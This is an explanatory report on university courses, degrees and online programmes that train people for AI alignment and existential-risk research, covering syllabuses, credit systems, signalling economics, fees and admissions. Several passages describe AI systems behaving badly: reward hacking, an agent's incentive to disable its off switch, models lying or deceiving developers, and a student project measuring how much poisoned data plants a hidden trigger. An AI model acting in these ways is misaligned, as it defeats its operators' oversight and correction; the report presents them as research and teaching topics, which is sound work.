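# University and certificate programmes for training in AI alignment and existential-risk research

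## The field, and the kinds of training it has

People who want to do research on AI alignment or existential risk can prepare at a university, in a free online course, or in a specialised bootcamp, summer school or fellowship. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing serious harm from AI, which also includes model testing and security. AI governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that guide how people build and use AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Global catastrophic risk is a looser term for the risk of very severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity would recover.

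### What the researchers do

*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, places technical work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. An empirical researcher works directly with existing models and spends much of the day programming. She might write several hundred prompts in which a model would score better by answering falsely, then count its false answers. A theoretical researcher decides what property a safe algorithm should have, then tries to prove which algorithms have it.

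A governance researcher might draft a rule that makes AI developers report serious incidents to a regulator. Most of the work is deciding what counts as serious, who receives the report, and how many days the company has to submit it. An existential-risk researcher might estimate how many people the world could feed if a nuclear war darkened the sky for some years, and whether the survivors could rebuild.

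The day-to-day work in these jobs has little in common. A course that trains people to program neural networks helps with the prompts but hardly at all with the reporting rule, so any claim that a programme prepares people for "the field" should specify which job.

### Six kinds of programme

| Kind | What it is | Who awards what |
|---|---|---|
| Credit course | A university course that counts towards a degree | The university awards credits, usually with a grade |
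| Degree | A full programme of university study | The university awards a bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree |
| Certificate course | A course that ends in a certificate of completion and carries no university credit | The organiser issues the certificate on its own authority |
| Bootcamp | Intensive teaching of practical skills over days or weeks, usually full time | The organiser may issue a certificate; the skill is the main return |
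| Summer school | A short programme of lectures and seminars outside term | The organiser may confirm attendance; a host university can attach credits |
| Research fellowship | A fixed-term, usually paid placement in which a participant does research under a mentor | The host gives a title and often a stipend; the participant leaves with a piece of research and a possible referee |

Credits and degrees depend on accreditation, for which an outside body checks the institution that awards them. In Europe the common unit is the European Credit Transfer and Accumulation System (ECTS) credit. Sixty credits make up a full-time academic year, and each represents 25 to 30 hours of work, including classes and private study. According to the European Commission's *European Credit Transfer and Accumulation System (ECTS)*, a bachelor's degree takes 180 or 240 credits and a master's usually 90 or 120,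 and students can count credits from one institution towards a qualification at another.

BFUG's *ECTS Users' Guide 2027* (2025) sets out conditions for awarding credits. It is a draft from the Bologna Follow-up Group, which prepares decisions for Europe's higher-education ministers, and the ministers have not yet adopted it. Under the draft, a provider must state what a learner will know and be able to do, and may award credits only after an appropriate assessment of whether the learner has achieved this. Institutions that award higher-education credits must also undergo external quality assurance. Other European institutions must then accept the credits as validly earned. Counting them towards a particular degree is a further step, which the draft calls recognition, and a student can be sure of it only if the institutions have agreed to it beforehand.

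That guarantee is limited, because the outside check may cover the institution as a whole without examining its seminar on AI alignment. An employer can learn from a credit that a recognised university assessed the work, but not whether the reading list was up to date or whether the lecturer had ever done research on the subject.

BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety online, runs part-time courses that take about five hours a week for five weeks. The total of roughly 25 hours is the workload of one ECTS credit, but participants earn none. Such courses could earn credit under the European draft, which recommends that institutions award credits for learning outside formal education once they have validated it. The draft also allows credits for very short courses, which it calls micro-credentials.

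### From reading groups to courses

Until 2021, most people who wanted to learn about AI safety taught themselves. 80,000 Hours had published an "AI safety syllabus" in August 2016, and enthusiasts ran occasional workshops, but the usual advice was to read through the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research posts, and ask researchers to talk. Neither method suited beginners who could not yet tell a seminal post from a half-baked one, and the conversations took up the time of very few experts.

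A reading group at Cambridge had the same trouble on a smaller scale. Newcomers came once, could not follow the papers and stayed away, while the regulars tired of explaining the basics. Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at the university, wrote a structured curriculum, and Dewi Erwan organised a programme around it. Ten leaders of local AI safety groups tried it between January and March 2021. The organisers moved the next round online that summer. They expected about fifty applications, received roughly 250 and admitted 168 people, who met weekly in groups of about five to discuss the readings with a facilitator.

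Bernardi recalls in *Jamie Bernardi since St John's* that he meant to continue his own research alongside the courses, but they took over. He and his colleagues founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports 400 participants in the first course it launched under that name, in 2022, and more than 10,000 people trained by 2026. These are the organisation's own figures, and they count everyone who took a course, whether or not they went on to work in the field. Bootcamps and mentored research programmes appeared over the same years.

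80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worldwide worked on technical approaches to reducing existential risks from AI in 2022. A single introductory course took in more people than that in the same year. Many of them did not intend to apply for technical jobs, and the field has grown since, but a field with many more learners than jobs needs some way to choose among them.

### Teaching, signalling and introductions

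A programme can help a participant in three ways. It can teach her something that makes her better at the work. It can give her a credential, which an employer who cannot observe her ability directly may treat as evidence of it. And it can introduce her to people, such as a mentor who later writes her a reference or a fellow participant who tells her about a vacancy.

The decision to apply depends on whether a programme's value lies in its teaching, the signal it sends to employers, or the introductions it provides. If the value lies in the teaching and the reading list is public, a disciplined person can get most of it at home. If it lies in the signal, reading at home won't help her career, however much she learns. The value of introductions depends on who else attends, and an applicant can learn very little about that from a syllabus.

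They are hard to tell apart because they all produce the same visible result, a former participant with a good job. Autor (2016) makes this point about schooling in general in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, a lecture note for MIT students. Economists had long explained educated workers' higher wages as the return on an investment that made them more productive. But educated workers could also earn more if school had taught them nothing, as long as more able people found it easier to complete.

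That second possibility comes from the economist Michael Spence. His *Job Market Signaling* (1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, since the employer learns what a worker can do only some time after hiring them. Before that, the employer sees only outward marks. The applicant can't control some of these, such as age, but can acquire others at a cost, and Spence calls those signals. He counts time and mental strain as costs along with money, so even a free course has a cost in his sense.

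In his example, weak workers are worth 1 to the employer and strong workers are worth 2, and education changes neither figure. An amount c of education costs a weak worker c and a strong worker half as much, because strong workers find study easier. The employer believes that anyone with at least the required amount of education is strong and pays them 2, and pays everyone else 1. The credential therefore raises a worker's pay by 1, and each worker compares that gain with the cost of the education.

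| Education required (c) | Cost to the weak | Cost to the strong | Who finds it worth a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Both groups |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | The strong only |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | Nobody |

The employer's belief turns out to be right only in the middle row. Weak candidates stay out when c is greater than 1, and strong ones come in when c/2 is less than 1, so the credential separates them when 1 < c < 2. In general, the reward for holding a credential must outweigh the effort and expense of earning it for strong candidates but not for weak ones. A certificate that almost any applicant can get by turning up doesn't keep weak candidates out, and a programme can also fail by being so long or expensive that strong candidates won't bother with it.

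Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 costs strong workers more but gives the employer no extra information, so a longer programme is not automatically a better signal. Signalling can also leave everybody worse off. If half the workers are strong and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With a requirement of 1.5, the strong are paid 2 but spend 0.75 to meet it, which leaves them 1.25, and the weak are paid 1. The strong gain only when they are scarce enough. If four workers in five are weak, the average wage without signals is 1.2, so the strong do slightly better with 1.25.

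The fact that employers require a credential does not prove that it picks out better candidates, because a requirement can persist even when it conveys no information. Suppose again that half the workers are strong, that the employer pays 1 to anyone without the credential and 1.5 to anyone with it, and that getting it costs the weak 0.4 and the strong 0.2. Everyone gets the credential. The employer finds that holders are worth 1.5 on average, as expected, and has no reason to drop the requirement.

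Unlike the programme in the numerical example, real programmes teach. Spence allows for this, but adds that education may stop working as a signal if it is productive enough to be worthwhile for everyone. He also notes that a characteristic can be a good signal for one type of job and useless for another. Finding a neural networks course easy may be a sign of a good experimenter but not of someone who can draft a regulation. The example also leaves out selection, in which a programme's organisers test applicants before admitting them. Employers can rely on that judgement when a fellowship turns most people away, even if the fellowship itself is pleasant and easy to finish.

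In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happens when a signal suddenly becomes easy to produce. They looked at Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire programmers for small one-off jobs and applicants send a short written proposal with a price. Before large language models such as ChatGPT came into wide use, employers valued proposals tailored to the job. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, where prices ran from $30 to $250. Effort on the proposal also predicted who would complete the job. Once anyone could generate a tailored proposal in seconds, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success among applicants who got the job.

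Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without written signals to isolate the effect of losing them. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These percentages come from a model, but the platform's records show that the signal did weaken, and a second team found the same effect. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the introduction of an AI tool for writing cover letters on a large online labour platform. Afterwards, the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers turned to applicants' work histories.

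The size of these effects will not carry over from small coding jobs to hiring researchers, which involves interviews and usually some test of skill, but the direction plausibly will. A certificate that depends on an unsupervised essay has become easier to earn for both strong and weak participants, while completing several months of research under a mentor who can vouch for it has not become easier in the same way.

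### What the evidence can show

Syllabuses, handbooks and other programme documents can show what a course covers, how long it takes, what it costs and whether anyone assesses the work. They describe what the programme promises, so they can't show what participants learned. Admissions figures show how selective a programme is before teaching starts, but a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that the selectors chose well.

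Studies of former participants can show where people ended up. It is harder to establish a programme's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened to participants and what would have happened without the programme. People who seek out a course on AI alignment were often heading for the field already, so a study needs a comparison group, ideally applicants who only just missed a place.

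Employers' statements and job advertisements are the most direct evidence of what a credential signals to employers, because they show whether employers ask for it by name. The absence of a programme from an advertisement is weaker evidence, since the recruiter may still value it. Much of the material of all four kinds comes from organisations that run or recommend the programmes, and successful alumni are easier to list than everyone who took the course and returned to their old job.

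## University courses for credit: what the syllabuses show

Credit courses on AI alignment tend to be in computer science departments and take mainly graduate students, though undergraduates often get in. Nobody seems to have counted the universities that offer one. The closest survey, *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026), found more than 350 undergraduate AI programmes at four-year American universities and examined the requirements of 66 majors and 87 minors. More than a third of the majors and just under a quarter of the minors require a course on AI ethics. These figures are weak evidence of how much alignment is taught, because an ethics course can cover bias and privacy without covering systems that pursue the wrong goal.

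Any count would also depend on which courses are included. Most of the AI safety courses that Stanford lists are about robotics, navigation and control engineering, where students learn to stop a machine from crashing. UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 692PA* (2025) is a one-credit seminar that meets with invited researchers for an hour a week. Both kinds of course teach AI safety in some sense, but neither would prepare a student for alignment research by itself.

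### Three types of course

Machine-learning courses, in which students train and test models, are the easiest to find. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) and Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025) are weekly graduate seminars that end in a research project. UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* (2026) also has programming homework and quizzes. Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) runs its lectures and labs over five days. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) is for master's students, and Stanford's *CS120* (2025) is an introduction for undergraduates. In UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025), students learn how generative models work before they study the risks.

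Mathematical courses cover many of the same topics, but with the aim of finding theorems about them. One is *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), taught at the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto. Its reading list includes lecture notes from three similar courses: the Harvard seminar, Roger Grosse's course on AI alignment at the University of Toronto, and Lionel Levine's course on mathematics for AI safety at Cornell.

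Courses on risk and society do not require programming. The University of Hong Kong's *CCAI9003 Artificial Intelligence* covers catastrophic risk from AI, and MIT's *Safeguarding the Future* (2025) covers catastrophic risks of every kind. The table omits the MIT course, whose weekly programme appears later.

| Course | Level and size | Preparation | Main topics | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
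| Harvard CS 2881R, autumn 2025 | Graduate; 13 weekly lectures | Proofs, probability, information theory, basic machine learning, Python | Model training, jailbreaks, deception, interpretability, economics, warfare | A replication project, then a final paper and poster |
| UMass Amherst CS 690S, spring 2026 | Graduate; 3 credits | Nothing formal; graduate machine learning strongly recommended | Learning from demonstrations and feedback, interpretability, oversight | Project 40%; reading critiques, homework and quizzes 20% each |
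| Princeton University COS 598A, spring 2025 | Graduate seminar; one afternoon a week | None listed | Robustness, alignment, interpretability, monitoring, governance | Project 50%, debates 35%, participation 15% |
| Oxford, October 2025 | Module for doctoral students; 5 days | Probability, optimisation, machine learning, Python | Alignment methods, evaluation, interpretability, governance | Labs and a 1,500-word report |
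| University of Tübingen, summer 2026 | Master's; 6 credit points | Earlier work in deep learning "helpful" | Safety of language models and AI agents | Weekly exercise class |
| Stanford CS120, autumn 2025 | Undergraduate; one quarter | Optional machine-learning recap in week 1 | Human preferences, interpretability, robustness, evaluation | Quizzes and a final project |
| UC San Diego DSC 291, autumn 2025 | Graduate; two classes a week for a quarter | Deep-learning refresher in the first lecture | Generative models, attacks on them, watermarking | Homework and projects |
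| Fields Institute, autumn 2026 | Graduate; 3 hours a week for 12 weeks | Nothing formal | Learning theory, game theory, debate, formal guarantees, decision theory | Final project |
| HKU CCAI9003 | Undergraduate; 132 hours of work | None listed | Catastrophic risk, alignment, governance, ethics | Coursework only, in six parts |

Most of these university courses take far more time than a BlueDot Impact course, which takes about 25 hours. HKU's course takes 132 hours, equivalent to about five ECTS credits, and Tübingen's carries six credit points, equivalent to 150 to 180 hours. In Harvard's official student evaluation (2025), students reported working about 5.5 hours a week outside class, which comes to roughly 107 hours over thirteen weeks when lectures are included.

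### Machine learning: how a system learns what people want

Sixteen of the 26 sessions in Scott Niekum's spring 2026 course at UMass Amherst dealt with how machines can learn their objectives from people. He began in early February with behaviour cloning, in which a model copies recorded human actions, and its limitations. For example, a driving model that drifts slightly out of lane soon meets situations that the human examples never covered. The next week he moved to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing the job.

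In late February the class covered inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a person's behaviour what reward she is pursuing. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Someone who takes the long way home, for example, may like the view or may be avoiding a dog. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which had its own session, therefore assigns a probability to each candidate reward. In early March the class turned to corrigibility, the property of a system that lets its operators correct it.

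From mid-March the subject was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots. People compare two answers and choose the better one, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward that the model gives to an answer. If A scores one point more than B, people should choose it about 73% of the time, and with a lead of two points about 88%. The formula allows for random slips but not for a steady taste for flattery, so a developer who fits it to the choices of people who like being flattered will reward flattery. Niekum gave separate sessions to models of human preference and to what anyone can guarantee about a system trained this way.

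In April the course turned to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's output from its internal activity. Later sessions covered methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, AI risks, and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. The last two sessions before the project presentations covered deception and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. Students who hoped to specialise in interpretability had one session on it, plus any work they chose to do on it for their projects.

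The night before each class, students handed in a critique of the readings with a summary, a strength, a weakness, a question and an idea for follow-up work. Niekum let them use AI for everything except short in-class quizzes, which were meant to be easy for anyone who hadn't relied on it too much. The quizzes counted for only a fifth of the grade, but they made it a little harder to earn with a chatbot than a grade based entirely on work done at home.

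Other machine-learning courses teach different habits. In Peter Henderson's seminar at Princeton, a presenter has eight minutes to explain a paper. Two students then defend it as if they were reviewers who wanted a conference to accept it, and two others attack it. The critics can't just call the experiments unconvincing; they must name the missing ones. The rest of the class scores the paper before and after the debate. For the final project, students work in teams of two or three and first write a short grant proposal with a hypothesis and early results.

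The Oxford course has a lab every afternoon from Monday to Thursday. Students begin with agents that learn the wrong goal in a simple grid world, and by Wednesday they are altering a language model's internal activity to see which parts of it matter. Any Oxford student may attend the lectures, but the labs are only for doctoral students on the Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems programme. At UC San Diego, *Safety in Generative AI* (Wang, 2025) has a three-part outline that lists existential threats alongside deepfakes and data poisoning, and gives the whole last part to watermarking.

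### Mathematics: debate, guarantees and decision theory

Yevgeny Liokumovich's course at the Fields Institute opens with four weeks on forecasting AI capabilities, the theory of deep learning, the stages of language-model training, and attacks on models. Weeks 5 and 6 are about the geometry of a network's internal activity, including the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction in a space of many dimensions. Week 7 covers game theory, with bargaining and collusion between AI agents.

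Week 8 covers scalable oversight. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Its supporters hope that a false claim is easier to refute than to defend. If a thousand-line proof contains a mistake, the honest AI only has to point to the line, and a judge who could never have written the proof may still be able to check it. This fails if the dishonest AI can spread the mistake across so many lines that no single line looks wrong.

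Week 9 is about safety guarantees. Suppose a network's score can change by at most L per unit of change in its input, and the score is m above the threshold for a decision. Then no input change smaller than m/L can reverse the decision. With m = 6 and L = 2, this worst-case guarantee covers every change smaller than three units, including those nobody has tested.

A statistical guarantee takes less work to get but is weaker. If a system passes 300 random tests, an engineer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 with a probability of only 0.99^300, or about 5%. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so this limit doesn't apply to the inputs he will look for.

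Week 10 covers agency and decision theory. A standard model of a rational agent assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and has the agent choose the action with the highest expected utility. If finishing a task has a utility of 1 and being switched off has a utility of 0, an agent that has a 10% chance of being switched off and will otherwise finish has an expected utility of 0.9. Disabling the switch would raise this to 1, so the agent has an incentive to do so even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Theorists of corrigibility look for an agent that lacks this incentive but still does useful work.

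Students present their projects in the last two weeks, and the whole grade depends on the project, which should aim at a new contribution to research. This is ambitious for twelve weeks, but Liokumovich argues that the field is unusually open to newcomers because so many basic questions remain unanswered. The course has 60 places, in Toronto or by video. It is free for students from the institute's sponsoring and affiliated universities, and others pay 500 Canadian dollars. It has no formal prerequisites, but someone who has never studied probability or optimisation would struggle by the second week.

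### Risk and society

MIT's course met on Wednesdays in spring 2025. February opened with a session called "The present cannot endure", followed by sessions on human agency and how people coordinate to solve problems, and a day for project work. The March topics were the game theory of nuclear weapons, the engineering of living things and transformative AI. In April the class learned to explain technical subjects and covered energy and climate, how to avoid tyranny, and well-being, and students could choose the topic for the month's last session. May was for projects. One of the fourteen sessions was on AI. The course's breadth is useful for a future existential-risk researcher who must compare dangers, but someone set on alignment research would need another course.

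The philosopher Simon Goldstein teaches the Hong Kong course, which covers AI throughout. Students read about experiments in which language models deceived their developers, alongside philosophical work on risk and on moral uncertainty (how to act when one doesn't know which ethical theory is right). They write case analyses, issue papers and a design proposal, and a group presentation counts for a fifth of the mark. These assignments are closer than any of the UMass homework to a governance researcher's work, such as drafting an incident-reporting rule.

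*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a course at the Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo that meets on seven Wednesday mornings for three and a half hours each. It is open to graduate students and to exchange students at any level. The lecturers start with machine learning and go on to alignment, but students don't write code. Teams pick a known failure, such as a model's tendency to output fabricated facts, and plan how they would test for it and reduce it.

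Tan and colleagues built the course because the Japanese courses they surveyed tended to focus on ethics and general literacy. For example, a short course at the University of Tokyo on AI and social justice covers hiring, policing and health care through discussion and essays. Their survey, which they call illustrative, covers few universities. Even with the one course in Hong Kong, it is weak evidence about Asia as a whole and provides none about mainland China.

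### The Harvard course

Boaz Barak is a computer scientist who divides his time between Harvard and OpenAI, where he works on alignment. Before he first taught CS 2881R in autumn 2025, he asked the public what the course should include. He wrote in *Call for suggestions* that he wanted to cover many ways AI could go wrong, from malfunction and bias to arms races and loss of control, and to borrow lessons from aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control.

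Some 274 people filled in an interest form. Barak capped the class to keep discussion possible and computing costs down, and he set an entrance test, which *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* calls "homework zero". Applicants from Harvard and MIT had until 4 August, a month before the first lecture, to reproduce a version of a recent finding called emergent misalignment. In this phenomenon, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated ways. He offered up to $40 towards computing costs. The staff then considered the results alongside each applicant's background and interest, and 65 students enrolled.

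That is about one for every four who expressed interest, though some of the 274 may never have handed in the homework. The test selected people who could already do a small piece of alignment research, and some had been involved in the field for a while. Jay, a student who wrote the post *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction* with Natalia and Atticus, was helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group. If members of this class later get jobs in AI safety, the course can be only part of the reason.

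The students met on Thursdays for nearly three hours, after commenting on the readings online. At most meetings, a group presented a small experiment on the week's topic. For the session on deception, the plan was to show how impossible tasks or conflicting goals lead a model to lie. Midway through the semester, the students reproduced one of five suggested papers with a change of their own, such as using another model or a different style of prompt. Most then formed groups of two to four for a final project, which required a paper of five to ten pages and a poster. Each group could claim up to about $500 for its project.

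Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) has abstracts of nineteen projects. One group asked how much poisoned training data it takes to plant a hidden trigger in a language model. They trained 175 copies of a small model with sixteen different proportions of poisoned data, and found that at about 3.6%, half of the triggers worked. Near that threshold, the same data produced the trigger in some runs but not in others. Another group had five models draft legal complaints for people without lawyers, and found that the models invented between 5% and more than 30% of the case law. A third group classified text by the model that wrote it, with 89% accuracy across seven models. These are class papers, so their figures shouldn't be relied on, but the work is the kind that junior researchers do.

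Halfway through the course, Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that he was pleased with the student experiments. He had feared that the groups would have too little time, and he came to value the failed attempts, which researchers seldom hear about. Office hours, usually empty or full of homework questions, had turned into long conversations about the future of AI. He was less happy with his timekeeping, because a group exercise had pushed an experiment and part of a lecture into later weeks. He also worried that students learn less when lectures get philosophical, and he called the course a "tasting menu" with no time to go deep.

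The head teaching assistant thought the course would have gone less well with only undergraduates, because the staff gave loose instructions and relied on students to care more about the work than the grade. He liked replication as an exercise because it is hard to do but easy to mark, since the marker can check whether the student's graph resembles the one in the paper. He would have shared the marking criteria earlier and started the final projects sooner, since the class had only about a month for them.

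In the official evaluation, 35 students gave the course an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Feedback on their work scored 3.59, slightly below the department's average, and several students complained of late instructions and requirements that changed with less than a week to go. When asked whether the course had affected their plans for study or work, 18 of the 32 who answered chose "quite a bit" or "very much so".

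### A teacher on OpenAI's staff

One objection to Barak's second job is that a teacher paid by an AI company may choose readings, guests and questions that suit the company, even if he means to be fair. The syllabus provides some grounds for this objection. A whole session covered model specifications, the documents in which a developer sets out how its models should behave, and Barak had worked on OpenAI's. Four of the ten guests on the published schedule were OpenAI employees, including those who lectured on content policy and the economics of AI.

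One student wrote in the evaluation that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student wanted many more arguments in class, including with the guest speakers, and thought that putting nearly every lecture on YouTube had discouraged such arguments. An outside critic worried that courses like this one skip over OpenAI's stated aim of building AI that can improve itself and focus instead on near-term harms that might embarrass the companies.

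Barak disclosed the conflict of interest in the syllabus and told students they could take any concern to him, other staff or the university's administration. He encouraged them to use models from several companies, and said he would consider it a success if they went on to work in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. In his mid-semester post, he admitted that he found OpenAI speakers easier to get and knew OpenAI's methods best, and that he wasn't sure how well he was handling the conflict. When a reader suggested writing to more people outside OpenAI, he listed seven confirmed guests from other organisations.

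The list is a good answer to the charge that students heard only from OpenAI, but a weaker one to the student's complaint about the industry. Four of the seven people on it worked at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the other three came from METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, small organisations that study the same companies' models. A sceptic of the whole enterprise would have been a more useful addition than another researcher from a rival laboratory.

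The critic's charge about self-improving AI is weaker, because Barak spent a full session on the subject, with readings on how fast an "intelligence explosion" might go. In the course evaluation, 27 of the 29 students who answered felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. The complaint about industry gospel appears in nearly the same words under several questions, so it probably came from one person. Students left with different views. One was convinced that AI safety is the world's most important problem, while another had learned "not to fear the rapid growth of AI". Still, people who distrust OpenAI may not have applied to a course taught by one of its employees, and their opinions would be missing from the survey.

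The problem also exists outside Harvard. In March 2025 Barak gave a guest lecture at Princeton on deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, using OpenAI's models as examples. At UC San Diego, the AI company Thinking Machines gave students access to its model-training service, and the course page carries a notice that sponsors have no influence on content or grading. Universities that want students to work with current models need computing power and people who have trained such models, and the companies have most of both. Disclosure helps, and so does publishing the lectures, which lets outsiders check for bias even if it makes some students more careful about what they say.

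Barak changed some of the guests in the second year. In autumn 2026 two Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, gave the economics lecture that OpenAI's chief economist had given before. The session on self-improvement featured Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and has criticised it since.

### What the syllabuses leave out

Teachers depart from their syllabuses. At Harvard, Barak sometimes changed topics and readings less than a week ahead. The formal prerequisites included proofs and information theory, but one student wrote afterwards that the course "doesn't use any real math" and another that some Python was enough. An applicant who ruled herself out because of the listed prerequisites could therefore have been mistaken, although other students found the readings hard without a strong background.

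Enrolment figures are usually missing too. The Fields Institute gives only a limit of 60 students, not the number who attended, and the Harvard figure is public only because the staff posted the evaluation.

A syllabus also doesn't show whether the course will run next year. New courses often depend on one enthusiastic teacher. A Harvard student doubted that CS 2881R would ever return, but Barak (2026) has posted notes on six lectures from its second run, the latest from 8 October. Niekum's course also appears twice in 2026, and UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 690S* (2026) lists the autumn run as open only to graduate students in computer science.

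The largest gap in the evidence is what students learned, as none of these courses has published even a test given before and after the teaching. The nearest thing to a measurement is the survey from Shibaura. Of the 35 students in the 2024 class, 19 replied, and 16 of those felt that they had at least "somewhat achieved" the aim of learning to reason about ethics and safety. Two said "not at all". Since 16 students didn't answer, the share for the whole class could be anywhere from 46% to 91%. The survey also recorded only students' own views of what they had learned, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show that the course caused any gain.

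One Shibaura project became a paper at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, after outside reviewers had read it. Such work is better evidence than a questionnaire, and employers can read the Harvard papers online. But students wrote most of these Harvard papers in groups, and Barak encouraged everyone to use AI as much as they could, so an employer still has to find out which parts an applicant did and understood.

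## Degrees and university diplomas: what the handbooks promise

A credit course takes a few hours a week alongside other subjects, but a degree takes a year or more and can cost tens of thousands of pounds, so applicants have more reason to ask what they will get from it. The degrees directly about existential risk or AI safety are very new, and far more has been written about their plans than about their graduates. Cambridge admitted the first students to its MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, a master's degree, in October 2025. The University of Florida is still developing a master's in AI safety, and the organisers of a diploma in Valencia hope it will grow into one. For technical alignment research, the usual university route is still an ordinary doctorate in computer science.

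### What Cambridge teaches

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, offers the MPhil, which lasts nine months full time or 21 months part time. The university schedules at least 48 hours of seminars. Two compulsory modules, "Fundamentals of Global Risk and Resilience" and "Frontiers in Global Risk and Resilience", take up 24 hours, and four electives of six hours each take up another 24. The elective subjects change every year with the interests of the staff.

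Another eight hours cover futures methodologies, structured ways of thinking about events that have never happened. In horizon scanning, for example, experts each propose early signs of a new danger, then discuss and rank them as a group. Each student also gets ten hours of one-to-one supervision, with two hours for each of her two main essays and six for her dissertation.

| Assessed work | Length | Share of the final mark |
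|---|---|---|
| Dissertation | Up to 12,000 words | 50% |
| Two essays on the modules | Up to 5,000 words each | 20% each |
| Essay on futures methodologies | 2,500 words | 5% |
| Presentation of the dissertation research | One seminar | 5% |

The seminars, the futures module and the supervision total 66 hours, or less than two hours a week over nine months. Students also run their own research seminars, but they spend most of the year reading and writing. This suits someone who wants to find out whether they like research, but will disappoint anyone who expects a full timetable of lectures.

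Written work counts for 95% of the mark, and large language models have made essays written at home weaker evidence of ability. Supervision partly makes up for this, because a supervisor who has spent six hours discussing a dissertation with a student should know how much of it the student understands. An employer may learn more from the supervisor's reference than from the mark.

Cambridge has already changed the course. For the first intake, CSER's *Course Content* listed one core module introducing existential risk studies and another surveying the causes of global risks and the difficulties of reducing them, and students needed only two electives. Existential risk no longer appears in the core module titles, though Cambridge still promises to teach it. The new titles are probably easier to explain to employers unfamiliar with the field.

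The older outline named five areas of risk: AI, biosecurity, environmental change, natural catastrophes and nuclear security. Even if a student could take all four electives in AI, they would get only 24 hours of specialised teaching on it, and neither outline includes any programming. The course prepares students better for comparing dangers, or advising a government about them, than for running experiments on AI models. It also aims to teach the pitfalls of irresponsible research, which matters more here than in most subjects because a careless paper on how an engineered disease might spread could help someone spread one.

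### Getting into the MPhil, and paying for it

Applications for October 2027 opened on 9 September 2026 and close on 8 December 2026. The funding deadline is also 8 December, except for the American round of the Gates Cambridge Scholarships, which closes on 14 October. Self-funded applicants for the first intake had until 30 April, nearly five months after CSER's main funding deadline, but they no longer get extra time. Both referees must also submit their references by 8 December, so asking them in December is probably too late.

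The University of Cambridge asks applicants for two writing samples of 1,500 to 3,000 words each, a statement of interest of about 600 words, and a research proposal. The samples can be on any subject, though selectors prefer academic writing about global risk. Applicants who submit their documents by the funding deadline can normally expect a decision before the end of February.

The proposal has a limit of 500 words, including references, and sets out a problem for the dissertation or one of the essays. It does not bind the student to the topic. It should show that she can choose a suitable question and plan how to answer it in the time available. A proposal on "How can humanity avoid extinction?" would show neither. A proposal to compare how two countries prepared for the loss of their electricity grids has a better chance, because a reader can see which documents she would need and when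 she would finish. Course leaders later match supervisors to each student's question, so students do not need to find one beforehand.

The academic standard is less clear, because the university and CSER stated different ones for 2025 entry. The University of Cambridge asked for a good upper second, the second-highest class of British honours degree, in any discipline. CSER's *Application Guide* asked applicants to confirm that they had or expected a first, and that their latest degree had covered something directly related to global risk. Those who couldn't had to explain why they were suitable anyway. The application for 2027 still has an eligibility section, where someone with an upper second can make her case. Prospects' *Global Risk and Resilience*, the entry on a British careers website, also says that applicants can come from any background if they can explain how it prepared them.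 In 2025, applicants who had to prove their English needed 7.5 overall in the IELTS test, with at least 7.0 in every part.

Fees at Cambridge vary by course, but those for other master's degrees at the university give an idea of the scale. The University of Cambridge's *Fees and funding* lists the MPhil in Population Health Sciences at £15,672 for home students and £43,296 for international students for entry in October 2026. The Bennett School's *Course Fees and funding* lists a £45,144 fee and estimated living costs of £14,895, a total of just over £60,000 for a full-time year.

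If the global risk course charged international students the same as population health does, each of its 66 timetabled hours would cost about £650. Much of the reading is available without enrolling, so the fee makes sense only for someone who highly values the supervision, the other students' company and the degree itself. A scholarship would change that calculation, which is another reason to treat December as the effective deadline.

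The first full-time students finished their nine months in summer 2026, and part-time students from the same intake will finish in 2027. It will be some years before anyone can judge the degree's value from their careers.

### The Cambridge PhD

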